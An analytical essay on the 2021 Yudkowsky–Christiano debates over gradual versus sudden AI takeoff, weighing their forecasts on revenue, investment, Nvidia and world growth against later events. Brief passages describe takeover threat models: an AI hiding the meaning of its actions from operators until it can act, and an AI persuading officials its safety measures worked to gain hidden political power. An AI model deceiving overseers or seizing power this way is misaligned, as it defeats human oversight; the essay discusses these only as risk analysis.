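# The search for early tests between gradual and discontinuous views of AI progress

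## The two views and the 2021 conversations

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it "takeoff". On the gradualist view, AI's abilities and effects grow in steps small enough that weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. On the discontinuity view, AI may pass from modest effects to overwhelming ones with little in between, even if the money, computing power and research effort behind it grow smoothly.

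The economist Robin Hanson was already debating whether AI progress would be gradual in 2008, on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, recounts that debate, which he had followed as a reader. Hanson expected decades of accumulating inventions, as in the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a process lasting between a few hours and a few years. By 2021 the best-known gradualist was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

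Which view is right affects what people should do now. A gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments would see the change coming. A sudden takeoff would give little warning, so any method for keeping AI safe would have to be ready beforehand. People had argued about this for years, but Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, found the debate disappointing because it rarely changed anyone's mind and resolved little.

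### The conversations

On 14 September 2021, at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky began commenting on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) in a Discord chat. Christiano joined late that evening, and the log of their argument became Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took part in the next session on 20 and 21 September, which was the source of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

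The index by MIRI (2021) lists several more conversations. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, talked with Yudkowsky on 21 and 22 September. Christiano and Cotra resumed talking with Yudkowsky from 22 to 24 September, and a larger group continued until 2 October. Christiano and Yudkowsky held a last exchange between 19 October and 27 November, on near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence.

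Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the logs, deliberately unedited, in *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021). The log of 14 September came out on 22 November, and the argument continued in the comments. There the two men gave their only clear pair of opposing numerical forecasts, on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. The last logs followed in February 2022.

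### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

"Takeoff Speeds" gave the gradualist view a prediction that events could prove wrong. Christiano expected world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The four years must end before the one year begins for the prediction to have content, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it also doubles. At the time of the debate, world output was growing by roughly 3% a year and doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

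History mostly fits the pattern behind this output-doubling test. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions, times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are crude, and there are few sharp accelerations to count.

The test is also narrower than the idea of smooth progress. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose AI can stand in for human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81. The total therefore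 grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so Christiano's prediction only just comes true.

If AI output quadruples every year, total output first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 0.5 to 2. In the four years before that, total output grows only from about 1 to 1.5. Christiano's prediction therefore fails even though AI output grew exponentially at a steady rate. A failure on this test would count against Christiano's forecast without proving that AI progress had jumped.

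The forecast rests on the claims that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and so comes first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. An AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year should therefore come before any that can make it grow by 100%, and Christiano thought the gap would probably be years. Investment is part of the reason. He argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform it.

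Christiano described AI research itself with a more exact model. In it, human researchers double the output of the best AI systems once a year. AI contributes little to that work at first and then steadily more, until its contribution equals that of humans at the crossover point. In the September sessions, Christiano said that each doubling would take one year while humans drive progress, then 6 months, then 3 months, and so on once AI takes over. All the doublings after the crossover (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months) would therefore fit within twelve months if nothing physical got in the way. Progress in this model is gradual up to the crossover point and very fast after it.

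That sequence assumes that AI simply replaces human researchers. Christiano thought it more likely that humans and AI working together would outpace AI alone, so research would speed up before AI could do it unaided. Either way, he saw no reason for AI to stay irrelevant until it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. He compared this with human culture, which he said overtook biological evolution when it became as fast, without first becoming infinitely fast. He allowed one large exception, which was that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI in AI research and then one day became willing.

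### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that something weaker always comes first. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical. But he denied that the weaker thing must have a comparable effect. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology could have less than 10% of the impact, and asked which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

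Yudkowsky described several ways that steady technological progress can fail to produce a steady increase in impact. A system built on nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the finished system's ability. Gradual gains in ability can also cross thresholds in the outside world. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide everything has good reason to act, so a smooth gain in skill produces an abrupt change in behaviour. Regulation creates thresholds too, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time. And an AI that helps to design its successors may speed up its own improvement in a way that no earlier technology has. Yudkowsky offered these scenarios as counterexamples and warned readers against treating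 any one of them as the foundation of his view.

He himself mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no year of 30% or 3,000% growth before then. He also objected to the essay's claim that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact "sooner". He replied that the impact would come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the two views also differ on when that will be.

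The next day Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture of smooth progress assumes that everyone with money knows which line of research leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to think across as many fields as people do. Otherwise someone could spend a billion dollars on the decisive path before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thought that real inventors often work outside the main part of a large field, as the Wright brothers did, where there is too little investment to guarantee competition. He granted that AI might come to resemble chip manufacture, in which rival firms add up many small improvements, but asked how anyone could be sure of that in advance.

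Christiano answered on 21 September that inventions start small and become more like industries as they grow important. He argued that big jumps happen where few people are working, and that for the same reason they seldom matter much at the time. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already looked like an industry whose progress was becoming easier to predict as spending rose.

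### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he called the brain technology of humans, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* states the general argument that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways but very close to them in evolutionary time, so evolution seems to have made a jump in returns, even if not in intelligence itself.

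Yudkowsky thought the lesson was about which kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved able to build nuclear plants. Since selection works by adding a modest number of genes, a fairly small change to an ape must have opened up many fields at once. Yudkowsky inferred that there is a core of generality, a mechanism of thought that works across very many domains as soon as something finds it. In his opinion, the AI of 2021 lacked this core. Systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had instead absorbed enormous numbers of shallow patterns. Such shallow systems would have to spread through the whole economy, past every regulator, before anyone found the core for Christiano's four-year doubling to happen.

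Christiano had tried to answer this example in the essay. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy change that would make them much better at both could sit unused for millions of years. Companies will select AI systems for usefulness from the start, and will make such easy improvements as soon as they can. Alexander compared the chimpanzee case to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to have a sales department, and sees its sales leap when it opens one. Only a company oddly indifferent to profit would have left such a large gain available. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might develop differently from apes but does not show that it will develop smoothly, and that humans still prove such a jump is possible.

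The example's value as evidence depends partly on what separated humans from other apes. On 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would follow if the cause was mostly brain size. He answered that it would be "a pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff. Christiano thought that size, or the number of neurons, explained most of the difference. He noted that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds well before humans appeared. He also guessed that extrapolating the effect of brain size among humans would put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, near an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky rejected that estimate outright. He asked why, if size were enough, intelligence had not appeared first in elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, or in the large dinosaurs.

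Cotra replied that the dinosaurs are evidence that brains acquired better algorithms at some point between dinosaurs and humans, but not that anything decisive happened between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require a major innovation in that later period in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry. The concession weakens the example as a precedent for AI. An advance spread across the whole primate line would already be old when humans appeared, much as Christiano expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to be old when it arrives.

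The same discussion produced a possible early sign. Yudkowsky said that if GPT-style systems stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture to get much further, that would be evidence that humans differ qualitatively from their ape ancestors. Christiano asked whether the small technical changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 already counted. Yudkowsky said they did not, but he declined to say which innovations would, because he did not want to help anyone find them.

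In the session that began on 22 September (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Bensinger doubted that the history of technology could settle such a question. In his view, facts about the physical world determine whether some reachable algorithm can, with modest computing power, reason about science as well as a person. He was unsure how the rule that innovations usually have little impact could help find this out.

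### Two hours and two years

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed much less than it first appears. Both thought advanced AI was extremely dangerous. Christiano thought people could ruin their future simply by creating new competitors with different goals, and that avoiding this would take deliberate effort. That concern had little to do with speed, but Yudkowsky saw speed as much of the threat, because an AI might grow too strong for anyone to correct it.

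Cotra then noticed that their estimates of the takeoff overlapped. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years, and the latter was roughly Christiano's own estimate. She asked both men for their probabilities across that range. Christiano ruled out two hours, because a system that could take off in two hours would come after one that could do it in two years. "Well, we surely agree there!" Yudkowsky answered. He said they disagreed on whether the two-year system clearly comes more than two years before the two-hour system.

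What people observe depends on the length of that gap. If the slower system arrives five years before the faster one, someone can run it, and it finishes its takeoff after two years. The two-hour takeoff then never happens, because the world has already been transformed. If the slower system arrives only a month ahead, the faster one overtakes it almost at once, and the change looks like a jump from outside.

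Christiano imagined plotting how long each year's best AI would need to take off without human help. His natural guess was that this time halves every year. On that trend, an AI that needs two years would come roughly 13 years before one that needs two hours, since getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. He suspected that Yudkowsky instead expected a critical range in which AI passes quickly from not taking off at all to taking off fast. Cotra proposed that the required time starts out infinite and at some point becomes finite, and that Yudkowsky expects the first finite value to be small, while Christiano expects it to be large and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

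Nobody could measure that quantity in 2021. All three accepted that GPT-3 would never take off. To compare the views early enough to matter, they needed ordinary events that would be more likely under one view than the other.

### Asking for predictions in advance

Christiano pressed for such events from the first evening. Yudkowsky had written that people who believed essays like "Takeoff Speeds" would find themselves "caught flatfooted" by developments such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Christiano did not think these developments had gone against him, and he read the years from 2015 to 2020 as evidence for his own view. He said that he, too, constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but that he saw more that looked like evidence against it. Since each man could interpret the past to fit his own view, recorded forecasts would correct for hindsight,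 and also for Christiano's inability to work out what Yudkowsky's view implied. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose.

Yudkowsky thought an early test would be hard to find because he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending the same straight lines. As he described the two views, he expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the growth itself ended the world smoothly. Christiano accepted that their near-term forecasts might match, but insisted that Yudkowsky could not then claim five years later that events had supported his view.

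Probability theory has a standard way to keep such accounts. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben gives 40%. If it rains, the likelihood ratio is Anna's probability of rain divided by Ben's, or 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Anna's score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so she gets one bit. If it stays dry, Ben had given that outcome 60% and Anna 20%, so the ratio is 3 in Ben's favour and he gets about 1.6 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally should, after rain, think Anna's view of the weather twice as likely to be right as Ben's. Bits from independent events add up, so ten bits turn even odds into about a thousand to one. An event to which both gave 90% adds nothing to either score, however dramatic it is, and a forecaster who gives no probability cannot be scored.

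Christiano's proposal in the comments followed this logic. He imagined five possible surprises, with Yudkowsky giving each a 20% chance and himself 5%. If none of them happened, he would get what he called a "bayes point". He would be right if the surprises are independent, because each one that fails to happen favors his view by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, and five of these ratios multiply to about 2.4, or 1.2 bits. If exactly one of the five happened, Yudkowsky would be about one bit ahead.

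## Revenue, investment and economic growth as tests

Christiano wanted to test the two views by the economic value of AI advances. Technical advances are hard to compare, because either side can say that a given advance came from a neglected area where jumps are easy. The Go program Zen, for example, was mostly the work of one programmer, so DeepMind's leap past it is weak evidence about fields in which many firms compete. Measuring revenue largely avoids that dispute. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on 14 September 2021, Christiano said that being "worth a lot of $" was the only general way to identify advances that people care about. He also thought that if a system able to end the world could come out of nowhere, so should products earning $100 billion a year.

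As a rough rule, he expected research to usually produce something worth no more than it cost. A return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case picked for its success, but a much larger one would. In the comments he gave the extreme example of someone spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year. It would not trouble him much if a field that spent $1 billion a year went from no profit to a profit of $1 billion a year.

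### Why Yudkowsky expected little growth

Yudkowsky did not predict such products, even shortly before the end. He thought rich countries already refuse most of the improvements that a little more cleverness could bring. In his account, regulation makes up most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and building houses is often illegal. He gave Bitcoin as an example of an invention that held off regulators long enough to grow. A slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have failed because e-gold was already illegal. He thought AI would likewise have to be clever enough to get around governments before it could change the economy much.

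He had another reason to expect world output to change smoothly: it adds up a huge number of products, most of which go through several stages of production, so a great improvement at one stage is soon limited by the next. In the September sessions with Christiano and colleagues, he guessed that having ten times as many programmers would not raise world output by much, though he was less sure of this. He also compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that can handle only 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless. He said that a more sensible civilization would build new cities with fenced roads for such cars, but that ours does not.

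The economic effects could also come too late to observe. Yudkowsky imagined that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano said the main thing he learned from the first evening was that Yudkowsky could expect a model to appear suddenly and end the world without expecting one to appear suddenly and earn a fortune. This ruled out most of the tests that were easy to state.

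Christiano and Cotra answered that the first large gains would come in industries that regulators mostly leave alone, such as chips, solar panels, factory equipment and shipping. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* took up the same question on 21 September, when Shulman went through the American economy by sector. He said that manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars and that the law already permitted robotic factories, so the limit was which tasks robots could do cheaply enough. Warehouses faced few rules, software development almost none, and finance had room for AI in sales and management. Even in medicine and law, a licensed person could pass on a machine's advice and so serve many more clients.

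Shulman concluded that very capable chatbots could more than double output, even after allowing for Baumol effects. These effects slow overall economic growth because sectors that technology does not improve, such as haircuts or nursing, become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending.

Yudkowsky objected that this listed reasons for optimism without indicating how much would go wrong. He said the same reasoning would have led someone in early 2020 to predict that some country would rush to build vaccine factories and sell doses long before American approval. Shulman replied that past growth figures already include the normal rate of stupidity, and that AI would still have a very large effect after discounting for it. He added that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of sectors, so they are a poor guide to warehouses or software.

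### Coding models

The most precise commercial forecast of the first evening concerned Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. Christiano suggested that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Taken literally, and counting from 2021, this allows at most $320 million in 2026. But he made the forecast offhand, introducing it with "maybe something like" and attaching no probability to it.

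Coding products have earned far more. GitHub began charging for Copilot, the first major product built on Codex, in June 2022. Two years later, Microsoft said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). In February 2026 the company put the figure above $2.5 billion, about eight times what Christiano's curve gives for all of 2026.

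Whether this counts against Christiano depends on what he was predicting. He said big jumps in value would surprise him, but he doubted he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if a product failed to make money. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Yudkowsky would have won that bet, but he would also have won it if coding models had earned almost nothing. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some number.

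To see how the speed of growth affects the score, suppose both views expect five doublings in five years, and each forecast is a bell curve. The gradualist forecast is fairly confident, with a standard deviation of two doublings, while the discontinuity forecast is less confident, with a standard deviation of five. These widths are illustrative, since neither man gave any.

| Doublings, 2021 to 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Likelihood ratio |
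|---|---|---|
| 5 | $320 million | 2.5 to 1 for the gradualist forecast |
| 8 | $2.6 billion | about even |
| 10 | $10 billion | 5.5 to 1 for the discontinuity forecast |

Claude Code's February 2026 figure falls on the middle row, and the industry as a whole has probably passed the last one. Christiano's remark did badly if it was a forecast with a fairly narrow range. But if he meant only that revenue would rise without a break, the same history supports him, because revenue went from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions and then to billions.

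Revenue from single products has risen much more abruptly. Claude Code reached its first $1 billion about six months after its general release, but it entered a market where Copilot and the code editor Cursor were already earning large sums. Christiano had expected individual projects to start working suddenly all the time, when someone supplied a missing trick, but he did not expect the best system in a field to leap ahead that way.

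Smooth revenue is also weak evidence about abilities, as both men noticed on the first evening. Christiano granted that programmers might take time to adopt a new tool even if its abilities had jumped, which would smooth the revenue. Yudkowsky added that competition can keep a seller's revenue well below the value customers receive, so better technology might hardly increase it. A smooth revenue curve is therefore likely on either view and supports Christiano's only slightly.

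### The leading laboratories

The revenue of whole companies shows the same pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year over the same period, from a much smaller base, and reached $14 billion in February 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined figure at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

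Both sides could cite that miss as evidence. Yudkowsky thought that people who extend trends get surprised, and here even the best of them guessed too low. Yet Christiano had said in September 2021 that he would happily bet against superforecasters on the future size of AI industries. He had also named low overall growth of AI as one of the signs that would look to him like Yudkowsky's world. His own view had AI "rising to absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's was consistent with AI staying small. If Christiano gave rapid growth a probability of 80% and Yudkowsky gave it 50%, to pick plausible numbers, the outcome is about two-thirds of a bit of evidence for Christiano's view.

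A growth curve does not show what will happen next. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* illustrates this with companies such as Tesla, which would outgrow the world economy if the growth of a few good years continued forever. People reject that extrapolation because they know what will stop it. To know what would stop AI's growth, they would need to know what the technology will be able to do, which is the original question. The two views differ most about the end of the curve, and several years of steady growth fit a gradual takeoff as well as they fit Yudkowsky's view that business could continue as usual until a sudden one.

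Nothing so far resembles the jump that Christiano ruled out, from $1 billion of spending to $100 billion a year. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, comes closest. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and more after that, and a year after the release OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. That revenue is of the same order as the investment, which is consistent with Christiano's rule. By the time the two laboratories reached $100 billion, they and their partners had spent many tens of billions.

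### Translation and romantic chatbots

In the November 2021 comments, Christiano tried to get Yudkowsky to disagree with him about particular products. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to doubling than to a tenfold increase. More precisely, he said most of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the market less than tripled.

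Suppose the market doubles in each of four years and grows tenfold in the fifth. The four slow years contribute four doublings and the fast year about 3.3, so Christiano's prediction holds. With only three slow years, it fails, because they contribute three doublings. A single large jump can therefore defeat the prediction only if there is little steady growth around it. Christiano also gave himself only about a 60% chance of being right with the limit set at tripling. Even if Yudkowsky had put the chance at 30%, a correct prediction would have favored Christiano by only one bit.

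Yudkowsky gave no number. He said large jumps in the use of translation were consistent with his model, but it was much less clear whether anyone could charge much for it. Google already gave translation away without much obvious profit. He told Shulman that "universal translators that finally work" would be an obvious place to look for a sudden rise, but that he had thought the same when GPT-2 came out in 2019 and no such rise had followed. Shulman put the existing translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year, and thought good automatic translation could create hundreds of billions in value by making it easier to hire people abroad.

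General chatbots now translate well, but their makers do not sell translation separately, so the original prediction is hard to score in dollars. Use of machine translation could have risen enormously while barely showing up in translation companies' revenue, as Yudkowsky suspected.

His own candidates for a jump in income were code and romantic chatbots, because regulators paid relatively little attention to either. He thought romantic chatbots would reach $1 billion a year before self-driving cars were allowed to drive freely on the roads, and said he would not be surprised if they had already done so in China. He listed a $100 billion industry in artificial companions, and a growing moral panic about it, among the things that might exist in ten years. Christiano expected social habits to change after the technology did, which would spread out the growth.

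Companion apps, which Yudkowsky treated as the natural outlet for lightly regulated AI, have been a much smaller business than coding tools or ordinary office uses of AI. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that they would take in about $120 million through mobile app stores that year. That figure excludes people who use a general chatbot as a companion, who may be the larger group. Shulman objected to Yudkowsky's example at the time, saying that sales, customer service, video games and logistics were all far bigger, and that large technology companies were already putting AI into their own services without asking anyone's permission. Most of the income since then has come from the kinds of use he described.

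### Spending on the largest projects

Christiano expected investment in AI to become enormous before takeoff. In September 2021 he estimated annual spending at about $100 billion on computer hardware research and about $10 billion on AI research, and said he was betting on something more like trillions. He expected investors to provide most of the money in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He saw no reason for so much investment unless there was some way to make huge profits from AI that bureaucracies could not block.

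A week later the two men put rough figures on their disagreement, using Discord's option to hide a message until the reader clicks on it. Christiano asked what Yudkowsky would think if Google spent $100 billion training one model while the whole industry spent far more. Yudkowsky replied that he would start to be surprised, though not extremely surprised, if AGI had received more investment by the end of the world than one of TSMC's chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was then spending between $10 billion and $20 billion on its most advanced plants. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano's hidden figure would be $10 trillion or something equally shocking.

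Christiano then said $10 trillion was about right for the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, data centers and research. He admitted he gave this estimate only after reading Yudkowsky's guess, but said it was the kind of figure he often had in mind. He also thought a fast takeoff becomes significantly more likely as the figure gets smaller.

Yudkowsky said that once particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outside observer should begin to think, weakly, that the world looked a little like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, Christiano's view would have predicted the result much more strongly than Yudkowsky's, by "maybe something like 20x" (about 4.3 bits of evidence), though Yudkowsky's would not be absolutely ruled out. This was one of the few times in the exchange that Yudkowsky gave a likelihood ratio for an event that could happen before the end.

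Spending has passed the lower mark. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $240 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Most of the increase was for AI. Their total for 2025 and 2026 would be about $1 trillion, a tenth of the amount that Yudkowsky said would favor Christiano 20 to 1.

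How much of this counts depends on what a "particular AGI megaproject" is. Stargate would meet the condition for Yudkowsky's weak evidence if it qualifies, but it is a collection of sites that also serve paying customers. If only the training of a single model qualifies, the known costs are far too low to meet it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that the models then in training cost about $1 billion, a hundredth of Christiano's example.

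Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, because nobody would have had time to explore the cheaper versions. Capital spending by the four large companies has risen by about two-thirds a year since 2024. That is very fast but far from tenfold, and it matches his picture of an industry that scales up in steps.

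The evening's talk with Shulman weakened the test, however. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get real value from them. Yudkowsky found this relatively plausible and arguably already happening. He could easily imagine massive use of AI chips in a world that "stays economically sad", with the profits coming from the fringes of the economy. A boom in chips and data centers would therefore not greatly surprise him unless it also sped up the production of most other things. His earlier remark about trillions being prohibited was stronger, and an observer who holds him to it should give Christiano more credit.

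Cotra proposed pay as another measure and asked whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year before the end. Yudkowsky answered that the best or luckiest already did, but that a base salary that high for a more ordinary engineer would fit Christiano's view better than his own. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. Those offers do not meet Yudkowsky's condition because they went to a small number of top researchers.

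### Nvidia's markup

Christiano expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and the price of computing to fall as Nvidia's markup shrank. Nvidia makes most of the graphics processors used to train AI, and he estimated that it was selling them at ten times their cost. Yudkowsky remarked that such a large and lasting lead sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano replied that the lead had not been worth much until recently, because Nvidia had sold few chips outside gaming, and that it would not last now that the market was growing. Google had caught up quickly with its own chips.

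Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name some of those other companies, and he chose TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Both saw problems with the choice, since two share prices are very noisy, China might invade Taiwan, and only part of TSMC's business was in AI. Christiano had made the same bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet even more for the next year. Shulman also thought other producers might displace Nvidia, although he expected the market to boom.

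The prediction failed badly. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Its gross margin rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75% three years later, which means that its average product went from selling for about 2.9 times its direct cost to about four times. These averages cover all of Nvidia's products, so they do not confirm the tenfold markup on AI chips, but they rose when Christiano expected them to fall.

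The failure does little to separate the two views, because Yudkowsky made no counterprediction. He said only that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and Christiano did not. But the result bears on one premise of the gradualist argument, Christiano's expectation that competition would wear down any large lead in an industry with a great deal of money at stake. In this case the amount of money grew enormously and Google and others built rival chips, yet one company kept an unusual advantage for years. A laboratory with a comparable lead in AI itself would be closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

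### World growth

Christiano proposed testing whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end. He thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. The only route he described was for someone to use a much stronger language model to flood Twitter with persuasive messages in favor of building houses. He said his view did not rule out such growth, but if AI clearly caused it, he would agree that events looked much more like Christiano's forecast.

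He wanted to exclude a year that showed 10% only because the economy was recovering from a pandemic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for much faster growth, avoids this problem by comparing each year's output with the highest level of any earlier year. It counts growth as explosive if output exceeds 130% of that peak. Suppose output falls from 100 to 80 and then returns to 105. Growth in the last year is 31%, but output is only 5% above its old peak, so the year does not count. The same method would work for a 10% threshold if output had to exceed 110% of the peak.

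The caution was reasonable. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by more than 6% in 2021, leaving it only about 3% above its 2019 level. The International Monetary Fund puts growth between 3% and 4% in every year from 2022 to 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast 3.3% for 2026. American growth shows no clear break either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, an essay on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's economic predictions, finds growth above 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

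Growth has stayed where Yudkowsky expected, but this is only weak evidence against Christiano, who had not forecast 10% growth by 2026. If Christiano had given it a 5% chance by now and Yudkowsky 1%, its absence would favor Yudkowsky by 0.06 bits. A year of AI-driven growth at 10% would be strong evidence for Christiano, but growth could strongly support Yudkowsky's view only at the very end.

Some more specific signs would come earlier. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were eagerly preparing a factory that could reproduce itself, including its chips, solar panels and mined materials, the world would clearly match Christiano's view. A factory that only turned refined metal and bought-in chips into cars without human labor would not surprise Yudkowsky much, and he expected it to have very little effect on output. Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing, also with only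 a modest effect on total output. He would be surprised if a process needed half as many people and did not become cheaper.

He also thought that by the time AI took over its own improvement, researching and making computer hardware and software would account for 10% to 20% of world output. The $650 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 is only slightly more than 0.5% of world output. Yudkowsky could imagine a rise in output that fitted his own view. If production of computing power were 2.5% of the world economy and quadrupled, output would grow by about 7.5%, and he would interpret that as part of an AI rapidly improving itself. The same growth figure can therefore support different conclusions, depending on which industry produced the growth.

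### Whether output measures the right thing

Some researchers reject economic growth as a measure of takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two effects may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to appear. Anyone who uses growth as a warning would have to show that the abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar.

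Kokotajlo described several ways humans could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human labor and years of building factories and robots. Becoming the hidden power behind a political faction might take only one very capable system that costs $1 million a day to run. An AI might need even less if only a small group of researchers opposed it, because it could win by helping to persuade those in power that its safety measures had worked. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so nobody would sell the technology that would have raised output.

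Kokotajlo compared this to the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still following its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, since other cases may support different conclusions, but it shows that a decisive shift in power can come long before economic growth speeds up.

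Under the output-doubling test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and fast otherwise. This test could mislead in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI spreads for years, everyone sees the danger growing and smaller accidents give warning. But new technology is slow to reach the whole economy, so growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff. In his other scenario, a government takes over the country's computing centers and builds an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gains control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff, although people had almost no time to react.

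Kokotajlo preferred to judge the speed of takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asked whether smaller failures give warning, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether people are alarmed, whether several groups share the lead, and whether the world has already become strange. These conditions bear more directly on why speed matters, but they are much harder to bet on.

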